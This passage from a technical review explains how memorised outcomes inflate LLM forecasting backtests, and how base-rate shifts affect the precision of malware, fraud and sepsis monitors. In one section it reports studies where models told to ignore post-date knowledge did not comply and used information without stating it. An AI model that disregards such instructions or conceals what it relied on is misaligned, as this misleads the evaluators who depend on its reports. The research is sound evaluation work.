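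The base rate also changed, so recency may not be the whole explanation. In the same collection, about 17% to 18% of questions that resolved before April 2026 ended in "yes", compared with 35.5% of later ones. The selection effect described in the previous section may explain part of this rise, since a recent question with a distant deadline is included only if it resolved early. A model that tends to answer "no" would do worse on the later questions however recent its knowledge was. The common test period falls mostly after April, so it can't separate this explanation from recency, but the usual check fails under either one.

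For the same reason, the gaps only roughly measure how accuracy declines as a model's knowledge ages. The shorter test doesn't rule out a substantial decline, because its 95% intervals extend about 0.05 in each direction.

### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of questions can solve this problem. Let $m$ be the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff, $m_0$ the score it would have earned honestly, and $L$ the improvement from leakage:

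$$m = m_0 - L$$

The backtest measures only $m$. If $m$ is 0.12, the model may have an honest score of 0.12 and no leakage, or an honest score of 0.20 and leakage of 0.08. The forecasts and outcomes would be the same in both cases. In principle, $L$ could be anything from 0 to 0.88, since the worst possible honest score is 1. More questions give a better estimate of $m$ but don't narrow this range.

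Equal scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. The older questions may have been harder, and leakage may have raised the model's scores on them to match.

The proof assumes only that leakage never worsens the average score and that leakage stops at the cutoff. Honest accuracy can change over time in any way. The range is wide because the proof assumes so little, and an evaluator can narrow it only by adding an assumption or information from outside the backtest.

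### What partial recall does to a Brier score

A model doesn't have to remember an answer fully to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial recall as a weighted average of the honest forecast and the outcome:

$$P = (1-w)P_{\text{honest}} + wY$$

Here $Y$ is 1 or 0, and $w$ is the strength of the recall, from 0 for none to 1 for a fully remembered answer. Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives

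$$P - Y = (1-w)(P_{\text{honest}} - Y)$$

The squared error is therefore $(1-w)^2$ times the honest squared error, which means that leakage removes a share

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

Suppose the honest forecast was 20% and the event happened:

| Strength of recall, $w$ | Forecast | Squared error | Share of honest error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 51% |
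| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Half recall thus gives three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer, which in this case reduces the squared error by 0.48. If the honest forecast had been 90%, the reduction would have been only 0.0075, because there was little error to remove. Leakage improves scores most when outcomes are surprising, so the share of questions that a model remembers is a poor measure of how much its score has improved.

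The benefit also depends on the base rate. For a forecaster that would otherwise predict the base rate, half recall improves the expected Brier score by 0.75 × 0.21, or 0.16, when the base rate is 30%, and by 0.07 when it is 10%. Leakage can therefore improve backtest scores more in some years than in others, even if the model has memorised every year's outcomes equally well.

The formula assumes that remembered information always moves the forecast toward the truth. It doesn't cover misleading information, such as an early news report that turned out to be wrong.

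### Two ways to estimate leakage

*Regression discontinuity* compares questions that resolved just before the training cutoff with those that resolved just after it. Memorised outcomes should stop helping the model at the cutoff, while its accuracy without them should change only gradually over time. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff is therefore an estimate of leakage. The estimate is unreliable if something else changes at the same time, such as the benchmark adding a new source of questions with a different base rate.

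The method measures leakage only near the cutoff. The training data may contain little text about outcomes from just before the cutoff, so the model may have memorised older outcomes better. To extend the estimate to the whole backtest, an evaluator must assume how the model's accuracy without leakage would change for earlier questions.

*Difference-in-differences* instead uses a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes as a control. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.12 before the cutoff and 0.18 after it, while the control's rises from 0.17 to 0.21. The control's increase of 0.04 is the estimated effect of recency and harder questions. The remaining 0.02 of the tested model's 0.06 increase is the estimated effect of leakage, so its leakage-adjusted score for the earlier period is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

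The control can be less accurate than the tested model, but the comparison works only if both models' scores would change by the same amount without leakage. A very old model is a poor control because both periods are equally unfamiliar to it, so the method counts the tested model's benefit from more recent knowledge as leakage. A change in the base rate can also distort the comparison if one model leans toward "no" more than the other.

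Zhang and Stadie recommend publishing an adjusted score, with its confidence interval, only if the method estimates leakage over the whole backtest. An evaluator shouldn't measure a jump at the cutoff and add it to a score that covers several years of questions.

### Planting answers in a model

To test the methods on a known amount of leakage, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B. Both were trained on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. All the questions had resolved before an artificial cutoff of April 2026. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other, so the second copy learned recent information but not the answers.

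The number of documents per question was 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64, chosen at random. With no documents, the two copies had almost the same Brier score. The copy with the answers was better by about 0.01 after one document, 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64.

With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The $w(2-w)$ formula predicted this difference fairly well but overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where recall was weaker. This evidence comes from one model, but the gain also rose with repetition in the Hubble models, which other researchers trained from scratch with test questions added to the data. In Zhang and Stadie's analysis of those results, 16 copies of a test question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

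The discontinuity method detected the planted leakage at the right date but overestimated its size. The copy with the answers had a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. At a date 120 days earlier, the estimate for the copy with the answers was −0.014. The actual average gain on the 988 questions was 0.024, less than half the measured jump.

### The lean toward "no"

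The jump was too large partly because of a base-rate effect. In the planted documents, 83% of the outcomes were "no", and the model learned this pattern as well as the individual answers. Even on questions for which it had read no documents, it gave "yes" a probability nine or ten percentage points lower than the other copy did.

This lean did little harm before the artificial cutoff, when only 17% to 18% of questions resolved "yes". After the cutoff, 35.5% resolved "yes", and the lean worsened the Brier score by 0.028. In a simplified case where a forecaster lowers every answer from 25% to 15%, its expected Brier score improves by 0.004 at a base rate of 18% but worsens by 0.031 at 35.5%.

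The discontinuity method can't distinguish leakage that improved scores before the cutoff from a lean that worsened scores after it. Zhang and Stadie attribute about 0.025 of the 0.052 jump to remembered outcomes, 0.015 to the lean and 0.012 to the jump that the other copy also had, but none of these parts is statistically significant by itself. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump at a cutoff as the total "footprint" of contamination, not as the amount by which remembered outcomes improved the backtest.

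Their experiment probably exaggerates the bias, since real training data contain more varied documents. But any model trained on a period when certain events were rare may still give them low probabilities later. Like the earlier forecaster fitted at one base rate and tested at another, it can become less accurate while still telling likely cases from unlikely ones as well as before.

### Results for released models

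Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps at the stated cutoffs of four released models. The controls were MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs were in January 2026. The last column gives the smallest jump that each test had about an 80% chance of detecting:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Estimated jump | Detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
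| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is significant. But the planted answers caused a jump of only 0.052, so these tests could easily have missed leakage of that size, especially in the first three models.

A second set of tests used difference-in-differences with GPT-5 as the control. Five models had done better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, by 0.006 to 0.060. After the adjustment, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to 0.020, and none was significantly above zero. The smallest detectable effects were between 0.046 and 0.098.

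Two estimates were significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a perfect control. The results also depend on the choice of control, since replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5-35B from 0.020 to 0.055. The test would also miss leakage that was equal before and after July 2025. This is a real possibility for Qwen3.5, because its developer gives its cutoff only as 2026.

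Zhang and Stadie did find evidence of leakage in one comparison. They compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with ForecastBench's archived forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. The archived forecasts were made before the questions resolved, so they can't contain remembered outcomes. GPT-5.5's relative score was 0.078 better in the 90 days before its December cutoff than in the 90 days after, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124.

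This comparison has a cleaner reference than the earlier one, whose controls may have memorised some of the same outcomes. But it includes only 60 questions from before the cutoff, compared with 339 from after it. The archived forecasts were also made further in advance in one period than in the other. Limiting this difference raised the jump to 0.108, though Zhang and Stadie chose the limit after noticing the imbalance.

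At dates other than GPT-5.5's cutoff, the same method gave jumps of up to 0.048. Zhang and Stadie also checked the December date with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose cutoff was nine months earlier. The interval for its jump ran from −0.019 to 0.328, so the check couldn't rule out another cause for GPT-5.5's jump. The evidence for some leakage in GPT-5.5 is fairly good, but 0.078 is not a reliable correction for its score.

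The method worked more clearly on programming problems, which have exact publication dates. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of problems solved jumped significantly at each model's own cutoff, by 9 and 9.5 percentage points respectively, and at no other date tested. The estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points. The control models had improved more than GPT-5 on later problems, so the assumption that they would change equally had failed.

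### Remembering cancer trials

Fezzi's November 2026 audit tests whether language models can predict if a Phase 3 cancer trial will run to completion. The main test set has 675 trials that started after 2015. For most comparisons, Fezzi left each trial's enrollment out of the prompt, because the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, and a model could infer from a low number that the trial stopped early.

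The base rate of completion fell from 84.2% among trials that started by 2015 to 75.4% in the test set. Fezzi's reference forecast gives every trial the older rate and has a Brier score of 0.193. A constant forecast at the test set's rate would score 0.185. The choice of reference has little effect on the skill calculated for Claude Opus 5.5, whose Brier score of 0.113 gives it a skill of 0.41 against the first reference and 0.39 against the second.

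DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.258, worse than either reference. Its ROC area of 0.72 shows that it could rank trials to some extent, but it often gave them probabilities of 0% or 100%. Recalibration improved its score to 0.162, but the recalibration used outcomes from the test set, as the unfair corrections to climate forecasts did.

Fezzi also ran a rolling-origin test, which moves the end of the training period forward. A conventional statistical model learned from trials that started by 2018, then predicted the outcomes of 286 that started in 2019 or later. Without enrollment data, its ROC area was 0.61, while Claude's was 0.88. But moving the date changed only the statistical model's training data. All these trials had finished collecting their main data before Claude's cutoff, so the test couldn't show whether Claude was forecasting the outcomes or remembering them.

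A more direct test suggests that memory played a part. Fezzi removed each trial's title and registry number and asked the models to identify the trial from its design. Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. When the models stated a definite outcome from memory, they were right 72% to 87% of the time. Claude had a ROC area of 0.887 when given only the title and number, almost the same as the 0.899 it got from the full design.

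Fezzi then used trials whose registry status became final after the cutoffs. GPT-5.5's cutoff was December 1, 2025, Gemini's was in March 2026 and Claude's was in June 2026. DeepSeek's is unknown. These are the ROC areas without enrollment data:

| Model | Main test set (675 trials) | Final from December 2025 (136) | Final from July 2026 (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
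| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

The base rate doesn't explain the lower scores, since 74% of the 136 trials were completed, about the same share as in the main test set. But the newer trials may have been harder to predict, so the lack of memorised outcomes may not explain the whole drop.

To separate these explanations, Fezzi compared Claude with GPT-5.5 on 93 trials that became final between December 2025 and June 2026. Only Claude could have seen those outcomes, but its ROC area was only 0.010 higher than GPT-5.5's. On the 43 later trials, which neither model could have seen, its lead was 0.237. If Claude's advantage came from remembered outcomes, its lead should have been larger on the earlier trials. The comparison is therefore evidence against that explanation, but it is weak because only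 nine of the 43 later trials had stopped early.

### False dates and dated claims

Some evaluators tell a model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether models follow this instruction. In the first test, a model receives economic statistics from, say, November 2008 and is told to forecast the next year without using any other knowledge from after November 2005. A second prompt contains the same numbers and restriction but gives the current date as February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, both prompts should produce the same range of forecasts.

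Eliseev and Seleznev ran the test on forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and economic growth for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. All three models failed. The differences between forecasts made with real and false dates were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the statistics from November 2008, the models usually forecast the start of a recession when the date was real, and made higher forecasts when it was false.

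This shows that the models didn't follow the instruction, but not that they remembered the outcomes. Some used events between 2005 and 2008, which a forecaster in November 2008 would also have known. The second test moves the restriction to the forecast date. The models failed that as well, but a difference could still come from recency or leakage. In one clear case of leakage, Qwen3 was given statistics from August 2008 and asked to forecast inflation a year ahead, and its explanation mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Models may also react to the date for unrelated reasons. For example, some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but the effect was too small to explain most of the failures.

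Another approach is to look for later information in the model's explanation. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into claims and search for the date when each became public. They weight the claims by how much the forecast changes when the model sees different combinations of them. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight that falls on claims that became public too late.

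Without search, three models had leakage rates of 1.0% to 5.2% on questions that resolved before their training cutoffs. The rates were 0.2% to 0.6% on questions from after the cutoffs, whose answers the models could not have memorised. The measure therefore seems to give few false alarms, although the two sets of questions came from different benchmarks.

Its main weakness is that a model can use information without mentioning it. When Zhang and colleagues had the models review their own explanations, the rate for Qwen3.5 fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score hardly changed, going from 0.195 to 0.201. The removed claims may not have helped the forecasts, or the model may have kept using the information without stating it.

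Training a model only on text from before the forecast date keeps it from memorising the outcome, provided the text is dated correctly. But training a new model for each date is expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev report that existing models trained this way are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones. Zhang and Stadie add that a version of a current model that hasn't seen the outcomes would need a cutoff before every test question, which would leave its knowledge too old to represent the model under test. Models trained this way are useful for studying forecasting in the past, but researchers can't use them to measure how much of a commercial model's score comes from memory.

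### Overlap in time-series models

Leakage can occur even if a model has never seen the series it is asked to predict. Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of numerical data, such as electricity demand and traffic, and forecast new series without further training. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced 401 datasets through the development of 22 such models and found that 94% had appeared in the training data of at least one model. Overlap is hard to find because researchers often rename, rescale or combine datasets.

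A model can also learn what happened during the test period from related series. In an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, a model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro after training only on other forms of transport, such as buses and trains. Its average error was 43% lower when the training data continued into the test period than when it ended before it.

Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect with more varied training data. They trained one model on stock indexes up to the end of 2019 and another on the same indexes up to the end of 2020, then had both predict the US S&P 500 index in 2020. Only seven of the 484 training series differed between the two models, and neither model was trained on the S&P 500. Up to May 1, a period that includes the pandemic crash, the average error was about 190 for the model with the later data and 217 for the other. After May 1,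 the errors were almost equal.

Language models can gain in the same way. If a model's training data shows that bank failures became common in a certain year, the model can raise its probability for every question about failures that year without having memorised any of the answers. As in the stale-baseline example, this improves its score even if it can't tell which questions will resolve yes. A recognition test like Fezzi's would not detect this, because the model doesn't need to recognise any of the questions.

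Meyer and colleagues propose using new test data that starts after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This removes leakage for every model, but it gives newer models an advantage because older ones have to forecast the same events with less recent knowledge.

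## Monitors whose precision changes with the frequency of the event

A change in the base rate affects a monitor mainly through its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Let $q$ be the base rate, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Out of all cases, a share $qt$ are events that the monitor catches, and a share $(1-q)f$ are non-events that set off a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives

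$$\text{precision} = \frac{qt}{qt+(1-q)f}$$

These are the expected results for 100,000 cases if a monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most cases are non-events in every row. When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the people who check the alarms still have 1,089 to check, down from 1,890, but only 90 are correct, down from 900.

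Written as odds, the formula is

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{t}{f}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For rare events, halving the base rate therefore roughly halves the odds that an alarm is correct. Halving the false-positive rate would make up for this, but catching more events wouldn't be enough, since the true-positive rate can only rise from 90% to 100%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. In the paper's example, a small network logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Citing research on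 operators of power stations and similar plants, Axelsson argued that most people stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false.

Axelsson also expected the base rate to fall, because faster computers would log more activity without a matching rise in intrusions. If the logs grew tenfold while intrusions stayed at two a day, the precision of the detector that catches every intrusion would drop from 67% to 17%.

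The formula closely matches the results from a real monitor. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on a hospital model that caught 62% of sepsis cases and had a false-positive rate of 12.4%. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalizations, so the formula gives a precision of about 14.6%, compared with the measured 14.5%. If sepsis became half as common and nothing else changed, precision would fall to about 8%.

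### Test sets with too many positives

Developers often test monitors on sets in which events are far more common than in real traffic, because a random sample might include almost none. The monitor in the table has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half events, but only 8% in traffic with a base rate of 0.1%.

Malware researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

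$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

It depends on the base rate because precision does. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on two detectors of Android malware, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They estimated that about 10% of Android apps are malicious, but the headline result for MaMaDroid came from a set that was 86% malware. They trained both detectors on sets with 90% malware, then removed harmless apps from the test set to raise its share of malware. The last row gives the score for simply flagging everything:

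| F1 score | 10% malware in test set | 90% malware in test set |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Flagging every app | 0.18 | 0.95 |

Removing harmless apps left fewer that could set off false alarms but didn't change how much malware the detectors caught. MaMaDroid's two scores imply that it caught about 97% of malware but also flagged roughly half of all harmless apps. Flagging every app would score 0.95, so MaMaDroid's 0.96 is less impressive than it looks.

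An enriched test set is useful for measuring the true-positive rate, which requires many events. The evaluator can then put the true-positive and false-positive rates into the formula with a realistic base rate. But this works only if the events and non-events in the test set are typical of real ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that its tests of sensitive conversations consist of deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates don't represent average traffic. Reweighting such a test to the right base rate would still give the wrong precision.

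Test sets can also be too easy. Malware researchers often label apps by how many antivirus programs flag them, and discard the uncertain ones. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that, in a large public collection, requiring at least four flags removes over 56% of the apps that any program flagged. On one dataset, a detector scored 0.84 when the researchers required 15 flags but 0.77 when they required only two.

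### Why the order of the data matters

A random split of several years of data puts later cases into the training set and earlier ones into the test set. This gives a malware detector an unrealistic advantage because malware comes in families of similar programs. The detector has usually trained on other members of a test program's family, even if that family did not exist at the start of the period.

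Pendlebury and colleagues tested this on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious. In ten-fold cross-validation, which ignores dates, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original papers, but a deep-learning detector did best over the two later years.

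They concluded that a fair test has to meet three conditions: all training data must predate the test data, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test set must have a realistic share of malware. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, for example, a detector can tell them apart by their Android version.

Part of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, since cross-validation trained the detectors on almost three years of data instead of one. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates the effect of time order from that of training set size by comparing time-ordered tests with random ones that have equally large training sets. Across 14 datasets, random order inflated the ROC area by only 0.023 on average. For credit card fraud, the inflation was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 payments but 0.013 in the full set of 284,000. Time order can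 therefore matter a great deal for malware and very little for some other tasks.

Newer malware studies still find large declines. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained several detectors on 2013 and 2014 and kept back the last month of each year as a first test. These are the average results for the one that did best on it:

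| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013–14 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

A change in the base rate can't explain the rise in missed malware, because the miss rate is calculated only over malware. At a constant base rate of 10%, these averages imply that precision would have fallen only from 80% to 75%. The detector failed mostly by not flagging malware, which a team that monitored only precision would have overlooked.

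The yearly F1 scores are harder to interpret. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps but couldn't find enough malware for 2017 and 2023 to 2025. F1 dropped sharply in 2017 and 2024, and the lower share of malware in those years may explain part of each drop.

*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) has the same complication. The fraud detector's ROC area fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 in a later period, so it got worse at ranking transactions. Its average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds, fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.537. But illegal transactions had also become rarer, which lowers average precision even for a detector that ranks as well as before.

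The decline can be much milder. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a standard detector of Windows malware fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months.

A detector's score on a single time-ordered split can also be unusually high or low. Chow and colleagues trained a detector called MalScan on one year of data and tested it on the next, for four pairs of years. Its average F1 scores were 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. They recommend reporting the average and spread of scores over several splits. They also found that the source of the apps can matter more than the date. When harmless and malicious apps came from different app stores, the best detector scored 0.94, but only 0.08 after the researchers swapped the stores, because it had learned to recognize the store, as the pneumonia network could recognize the hospital.

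Sorting the data by date isn't enough if the evaluator then tunes the monitor on the test period. This is the same mistake as in the unfair corrections to climate forecasts. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that some intrusion detectors set their alarm threshold using all the scores in the test data.

### What the pandemic sepsis alerts can show

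The number of alarms is a poor guide to a monitor's precision, as the rise in sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals showed when COVID-19 arrived. Wong and colleagues found that the daily share of patients with an alert held steady at 9% to 10% for the eight weeks before the first cases, then reached 21% three weeks after them and 23% a week later. The timing supports the nurses at the University of Michigan who had complained of too many alerts.

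The absence of healthier patients can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%, not 21%. So the patients in the hospitals must also have set off more alerts than before.

But the researchers did not check whether the alerts were correct. Suppose the model always catches 60% of patients with sepsis, and its false-positive rate was 7% before the pandemic. An alert share of 9% then implies a sepsis rate of 3.8%. At least two very different changes could have raised the alert share to 21%:

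| | Sepsis rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 3.8% | 7% | 25% |
| After, if only the sepsis rate rose | 26% | 7% | 75% |
| After, if only false alarms rose | 3.8% | 19% | 11% |

Precision could have tripled or fallen by more than half with the same number of alerts. The actual change was probably between these extremes, since COVID-19 made more patients critically ill and changed the model's inputs for patients without sepsis. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts may not have been useful, because hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial infections.

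### Estimating a new base rate without labels

Evaluators can do better than counting alarms if they assume label shift, in which events become more or less common but look the same as before. The warning sign from the earlier examples appears in 75% of harmful cases and 25% of harmless ones. A monitor that relies on this sign and is calibrated at a base rate of 10% gives a 25% probability of harm when the sign is present and 3.6% when it is absent. This month, 400 of 1,000 new cases have the sign, and nobody knows yet which are harmful.

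If the evaluator already knows the new base rate, adjusting the monitor's probabilities is easy. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard formula. For an old base rate $q$, a new one $q'$ and an original probability $p$, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{\frac{q'}{q}\,p}{\frac{q'}{q}\,p+\frac{1-q'}{1-q}\,(1-p)}$$

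With a new rate of 30%, a probability of 25% becomes 0.75/(0.75 + 0.58), or 56%, and 3.6% becomes 12.5%.

When the new rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it by *expectation-maximisation*, a method that alternates between guessing the base rate and updating the individual probabilities:

1. Start with the old base rate as the guess.
2. Use the formula to adjust every case's probability to the guess.
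3. Average the adjusted probabilities, and make that average the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the example, the average after one round is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 3.6%, or 12.1%. The guess keeps rising:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated base rate | 10% | 12.1% | 14.4% | 20.6% | 26.8% | 29.0% | 30% |

This is slow because the warning sign is weak evidence. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds in simulations with a neural network that classified about 90% of cases correctly.

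The confusion-matrix method gets the same answer in one step. Lipton and colleagues studied it in detail, though epidemiologists had used the idea since the 1960s. The evaluator measures the true-positive and false-positive rates on old labeled data, then looks only at the share $g$ of new cases that the monitor flags. Since $g = qt+(1-q)f$,

$$q = \frac{g-f}{t-f} = \frac{0.40-0.25}{0.75-0.25} = 0.30$$

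This method works without calibrated probabilities, as long as the monitor can tell events from non-events. As $t$ and $f$ get closer, the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes very noisy. Here the standard error with 1,000 cases is about three percentage points, even if $t$ and $f$ are known exactly. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier, weighting each old case by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one. In the example, harmful cases would get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and harmless ones 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

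Neither method estimates the base rate exactly in practice. Saerens and colleagues trained their network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it where one class made up only 10% of cases. Expectation-maximisation estimated that share at 14.7%, and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. Adjusting for these estimates still raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6% with expectation-maximisation and 93.1% with the confusion-matrix method. Adjusting for the true rate would have given 94.0%.

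### When the harmful cases look different

All of these methods fail if the harmful cases change. Suppose the true base rate is again 30%, but attackers have changed their methods so that only half of harmful cases have the sign. The monitor now finds the sign in 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 25% = 32.5% of cases. The confusion-matrix method estimates the base rate as (0.325 − 0.25)/0.5 = 15%, half the true rate, and expectation-maximisation gives the same estimate.

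The adjusted probabilities are wrong too, even for an evaluator who somehow knows the true base rate:

| | Sign present | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | 46% | 22% |
| Adjusted to the estimated rate of 15% | 35% | 6% |
| Adjusted to the true rate of 30% | 56% | 12.5% |

If the new attacks had the sign only as often as harmless cases do, both methods would estimate that attacks had stopped.

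Changes in the harmless cases are just as serious when events are rare. For the monitor with a 90% true-positive rate, if the base rate is 0.1%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.2% would more than triple the confusion-matrix estimate of the base rate, from 0.1% to 0.32%.

An evaluator can't test the label shift assumption with yes/no outputs, because almost any share of flagged cases fits some base rate. A monitor with many possible scores allows a partial check. Under label shift, the new distribution of scores has to be a mixture of the old distributions for harmful and harmless cases. If no mixture fits well, the assumption is wrong, though a good fit doesn't prove it right.

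COVID-19 introduced a new kind of sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts from March 2020 to November 2022. Sepsis associated with COVID-19 occurred in 1.5% of stays and presumed bacterial sepsis in 7.1%. In the first months, a third of the patients with COVID-19 sepsis died, compared with about 15% of those with bacterial sepsis. A model from 2019 would have had no cases of COVID-19 sepsis in its training data, so label-shift correction would have been unreliable.

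*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* divides each class into subclasses and estimates how common each subclass has become. This could handle a shift from one known type of fraud to another, but not the appearance of a type that was missing from the old data.

### Labels that are missing, late or changed by the alarm

The surest way to find the new base rate is to check what actually happened, but organizations often investigate only the cases that their monitor flags. They can then measure precision but not how many events they miss. Suppose a bank's monitor starts with the usual 90% and 1% rates, and fraud makes up 1% of 100,000 payments. Either of two changes would look almost the same to the investigators:

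| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Fraud becomes half as common | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| The monitor catches only 45% of fraud | 450 | 990 | 31% |

The bank could tell whether the monitor has got worse or fraud has become rarer by also investigating a random sample of payments that the monitor did not flag. In 1,000 such payments, it should expect about six frauds in the first case, but probably none or one in the second.

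*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) shows how incomplete labels might be. It simulates 1.56 million payments, so the true number of criminal ones is known: 2,995, or 0.19%. The confirmed labels cover only 14.5% of those. An evaluator who counted every other payment as legitimate would put the base rate at about 0.03%.

Data from an earlier period can sometimes provide reliable examples of non-events. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests AI-text detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release, and finds very low false-positive rates for the detectors' firm "AI" labels. The study can't measure how much AI writing the detectors miss, because nobody knows which recent applicants used AI. Even the false-positive rates could become outdated if people start to write more like chatbots.

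Labels that arrive late make recent months look worse than they were. If the bank has confirmed only 60% of frauds after a month, a true precision of 48% appears to be 29%. Comparing months fairly therefore requires measuring each one after the same delay. The delay is long for malware because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly for this reason.

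An alarm can also lower its own measured precision by preventing the event it predicted. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of mortality and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Suppose a monitor predicts death and flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would die without extra treatment. If the alerts reduce deaths by 19%, 162 die, and measured precision falls from 20% to 16%. If a hospital retrained the model on these records, the model would underestimate such patients' risk of dying without extra treatment.

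Withholding some alerts at random would reveal the true risk, but doctors can't ethically withhold sepsis alerts. A bank could let through a few of the small payments it flags, chosen at random.

### Monitors of AI traffic

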